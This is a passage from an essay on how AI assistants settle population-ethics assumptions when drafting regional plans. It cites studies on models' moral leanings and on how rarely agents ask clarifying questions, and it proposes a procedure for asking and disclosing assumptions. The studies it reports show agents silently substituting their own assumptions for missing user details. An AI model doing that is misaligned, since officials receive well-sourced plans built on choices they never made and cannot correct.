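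If an assistant decides how to treat population size without asking, its own leanings may affect the plan. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, gave five classic dilemmas to models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models mostly emphasised preventing harm and being fair, but differed in how willing they were to decide and in how much weight they gave to rules and outcomes. They usually defended their choices when challenged.

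Other tests have measured how utilitarian models are. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared six models on 32 dilemmas and found clear differences. QwQ endorsed utilitarian choices most and GPT-4.1 least. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 older models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. Most of the models were more opposed than the public to harming some people to help others. Most also agreed more strongly than the public that we should help everyone impartially, even if it requires personal sacrifice, although the larger models were closer to the public on this.

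An assistant that leans towards impartiality might count newcomers and neighbouring regions when the council wanted to count only residents. But impartiality doesn't determine the value of extra births, because two impartial people can still disagree about Growth if one holds the total view and the other holds the average view.

An assistant's habits of measurement may affect its choice of plan more than its moral leanings do. According to *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), researchers who test search engines and similar systems almost always compare average performance across users, usually without noticing that this is a value judgement. Using totals instead would make no difference there, because the systems being compared serve the same users. An assistant that summarised the regional plans by welfare per head, because averages are the usual summary, would choose Renewal.

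No published test appears to examine how language models handle population ethics when they make plans. The dilemmas and questionnaires above are about harming, saving and helping people who already exist. Researchers could design a better test by giving a model Renewal and Growth several times, changing only the number of extra births, the order of the plans and the wording of the request. They could then check whether the recommendation changed and whether the response explained why to the user.

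### How often assistants ask

Many assistants fail to ask about missing information, even when they can recognise that it is missing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when given only the question, the models nearly always answered it. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on at most about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

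Giving the models relevant passages to read made them ask clarifying questions even less often. An official population table might have the same effect on a planning assistant by making the request look easier to answer than it is. The models were also much less likely than people to attribute an ambiguity to missing scope, such as the area or level of detail a question is about.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test on three research agents, which search for documents and write long reports. The researchers removed details such as time, place and population from users' questions. GPT-5.4 with search tools then asked for clarification in at most 1.7 percent of runs on any of the three sets of questions, and the other two agents never asked. When the researchers removed several kinds of detail at once, GPT-5.4 asked in 13 to 18 percent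 of runs, and the others in 2 percent or fewer.

When details were missing, the agents' reports met users' needs much less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before. One question, for example, was about using a drug to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote largely about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. An official could likewise receive a carefully sourced plan for the wrong group of residents and have no reason to suspect a problem.

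Agents can ask questions far more often when asking is easy. Pu and colleagues gave several agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47 percent of one set of tasks without the tool and 78 percent with it. Agents used the tool in anywhere from none to 97 percent of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. These tasks had correct answers that the simulated user knew, which isn't true of the value of extra births.

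### Objections to deferring

An assistant that defers on everything will ask too many questions, because a 30-year plan involves hundreds of assumptions and confirming each one could take an official as much work as writing the plan. Some agents need fewer questions than others to get the same benefit. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both improved by 32 percentage points when they could ask questions, but Sonnet asked about half as many. Agents can also adjust how much they ask to suit the user. Sonnet asked 266 questions when its instructions described the user as sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It also made less progress on the tasks when it asked less, so an instruction not to bother the user can reduce how much the assistant gets done.

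Some users have no settled view for the assistant to defer to. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming agents, distinguishes whether a user can answer a question from whether the answer would help. Few officials could say what critical level they favour, but more could say whether they would accept slightly worse prospects for the region's expected children in return for 40,000 additional children with decent lives. If the official still has no view, the assistant should not invent one. The Model Spec passage that thezvi quotes similarly says that a model may help people reflect but should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as their decision.

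The plan also affects people other than the user. Under Growth, the 36,000 newcomers would each gain 5 units of welfare, but an official who represents current residents may have no reason to mention them. OpenAI's revised document partly addresses this. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and attend to the circumstances of those affected. The council may be entitled to leave newcomers out of its ranking, but the assistant should still report what would happen to them, so that councillors know whom they are leaving out. If a plan would seriously harm people outside the region, the council's permission is not enough to make it acceptable.

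What the assistant shows first can also influence the answer. An official who first reads that Growth adds 3.3 million units of welfare may judge everything afterwards against that number, while one who first reads that Growth lowers the average by one unit may start out opposed to it. Psychologists call this anchoring. The assistant can reduce the risk by asking its question before it reveals which plan each answer favours, and by presenting the number of people and their welfare together. Developers could also vary the order of the plans between users, which would at least stop the same plan from always having the advantage.

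### When to ask and what to disclose

A working procedure needs to catch the few assumptions that matter without questioning the official about all the others.

1. Check whether any option changes births, deaths or moves. If none does, use the official forecast and say so.
2. Rank the options under several reasonable readings of the request, including different views about the value of population size.
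3. If the same option comes first every time, recommend it and state the main assumption in a sentence.
4. If the ranking changes, look for an answer in the user's earlier instructions, the law and the commissioning body's policies.
5. If these don't settle it, ask one question about the assumption that changes the ranking.
6. If the user has no view or doesn't reply in time, show the options side by side and label any choice as provisional.

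To pick the question in step 5, the assistant could borrow a score that Pu and colleagues used to decide which details to remove from their tasks:

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

Criticality and guessability can each be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is high if a task would fail without the detail, and guessability is high if an agent could infer the detail from context. Whether to count the next generation is critical here, because Growth is better if only today's residents count. But someone who asks for a 30-year plan almost certainly wants to include that generation, so guessability is 1 and the priority is 0. Whether the 40,000 extra births count as a benefit is just as critical, and nothing in the request helps the assistant guess, so the priority is 1 and the assistant should ask.

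Suppose the official is away and the assistant has to deliver a draft. It counts the newcomers' welfare wherever they live, so 1,336,000 people exist under both plans. They have 81.12 million units of welfare under Renewal and 80.8 million under Growth, a difference of 320,000. The extra children would have 2 million units between them. Renewal is therefore better if their births have no weight, and Growth is better on the total view. On the critical-level view, the ranking changes at a critical level of 42, which is 70 percent of today's residents' average welfare of 60 under Renewal. The assistant could attach this note to the draft:

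> Growth would bring about 36,000 people to the region who would otherwise live elsewhere, and lead to about 40,000 births that would not happen under Renewal. I counted the newcomers' welfare under both plans but gave the extra births no weight, and on that basis Renewal is slightly better. Growth is better if you think adding a person whose life goes 70 percent as well as the average resident's would be an improvement. The number of births is uncertain, but with fewer than 6,400, Renewal would be better even if you counted those lives in full. How to count the births is for the council to decide, and I can revise the ranking once it has.

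The figure of 6,400 comes from dividing the 320,000-unit difference by the 50 units each extra child would have. Without it, the council might spend a long time debating the value of births that a weak subsidy would never produce.

A note like this is a poor substitute for asking. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues compared, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers in which the agent hadn't noticed the gap. They suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, in which case the assumptions themselves may not have made the answers worse. Still, disclosing a wrong assumption doesn't correct it, and helps only if somebody reads the note and can still change the plan.

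### The same advice given many times

An effect too small to mention in one conversation can become large when an assistant gives the same advice to many people. Suppose a million couples ask an assistant about housing, work or when to have children, and each conversation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing whether a child is born. If the advice is as likely to add a birth as to prevent one, the effects mostly cancel out, and the total typically changes by about 30 births. If the advice always pushes in the same direction, the total changes by about 1,000.

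If an assistant's influence on couples' decisions is random in direction, the typical net change in births is about the square root of the expected number affected, whereas a consistent push adds up in full. If a hundred million conversations were expected to affect 100,000 births, the net change would be about 300 with random influence and 100,000 with a consistent push. An assistant can't detect this difference by applying the size test to one conversation at a time, because each couple's decision is far below any sensible threshold.

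Plans that rely on people moving from elsewhere in the country can each look reasonable even when too few people are willing to move to fulfil them all. Suppose 200 councils each ask the same assistant for a plan, and it advises each to build for 5,000 of these newcomers. Together they would be planning for a million people. If only 300,000 are willing to move, the councils will build for 700,000 people who never arrive.

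Studies offer some evidence that a model's leanings recur from one conversation to the next. Marraffini and colleagues found a consistent moral preference in 25 of their 30 measurements, even though they repeated each question many times with different wording. Neuman and colleagues found broadly similar judgements across models from eight companies, so using several assistants might not remove a shared leaning. But these studies measured models' answers, not whether users acted on them. They also didn't cover having children or moving house, so we can't use them to estimate how many births or moves the advice changes.

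Developers can look for such effects more easily than any single assistant or user. They can put the same family or housing question to a model thousands of times, vary irrelevant details, and check whether the advice leans towards more or fewer children. They could also compare the growth assumptions in plans that the model drafts for different regions, and warn councils if the assumptions can't all come true.

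If a developer finds that an assistant's advice leans toward larger or smaller families, the developer would do better to remove hidden assumptions about family size than to adjust the advice until births return to an official forecast, which would treat the forecast as a target. Couples could then decide for themselves, even if the number of births changed. Advice that changes no births is not obviously the right goal, because accurate information about childcare costs may help some couples have a child they want and lead others to wait.
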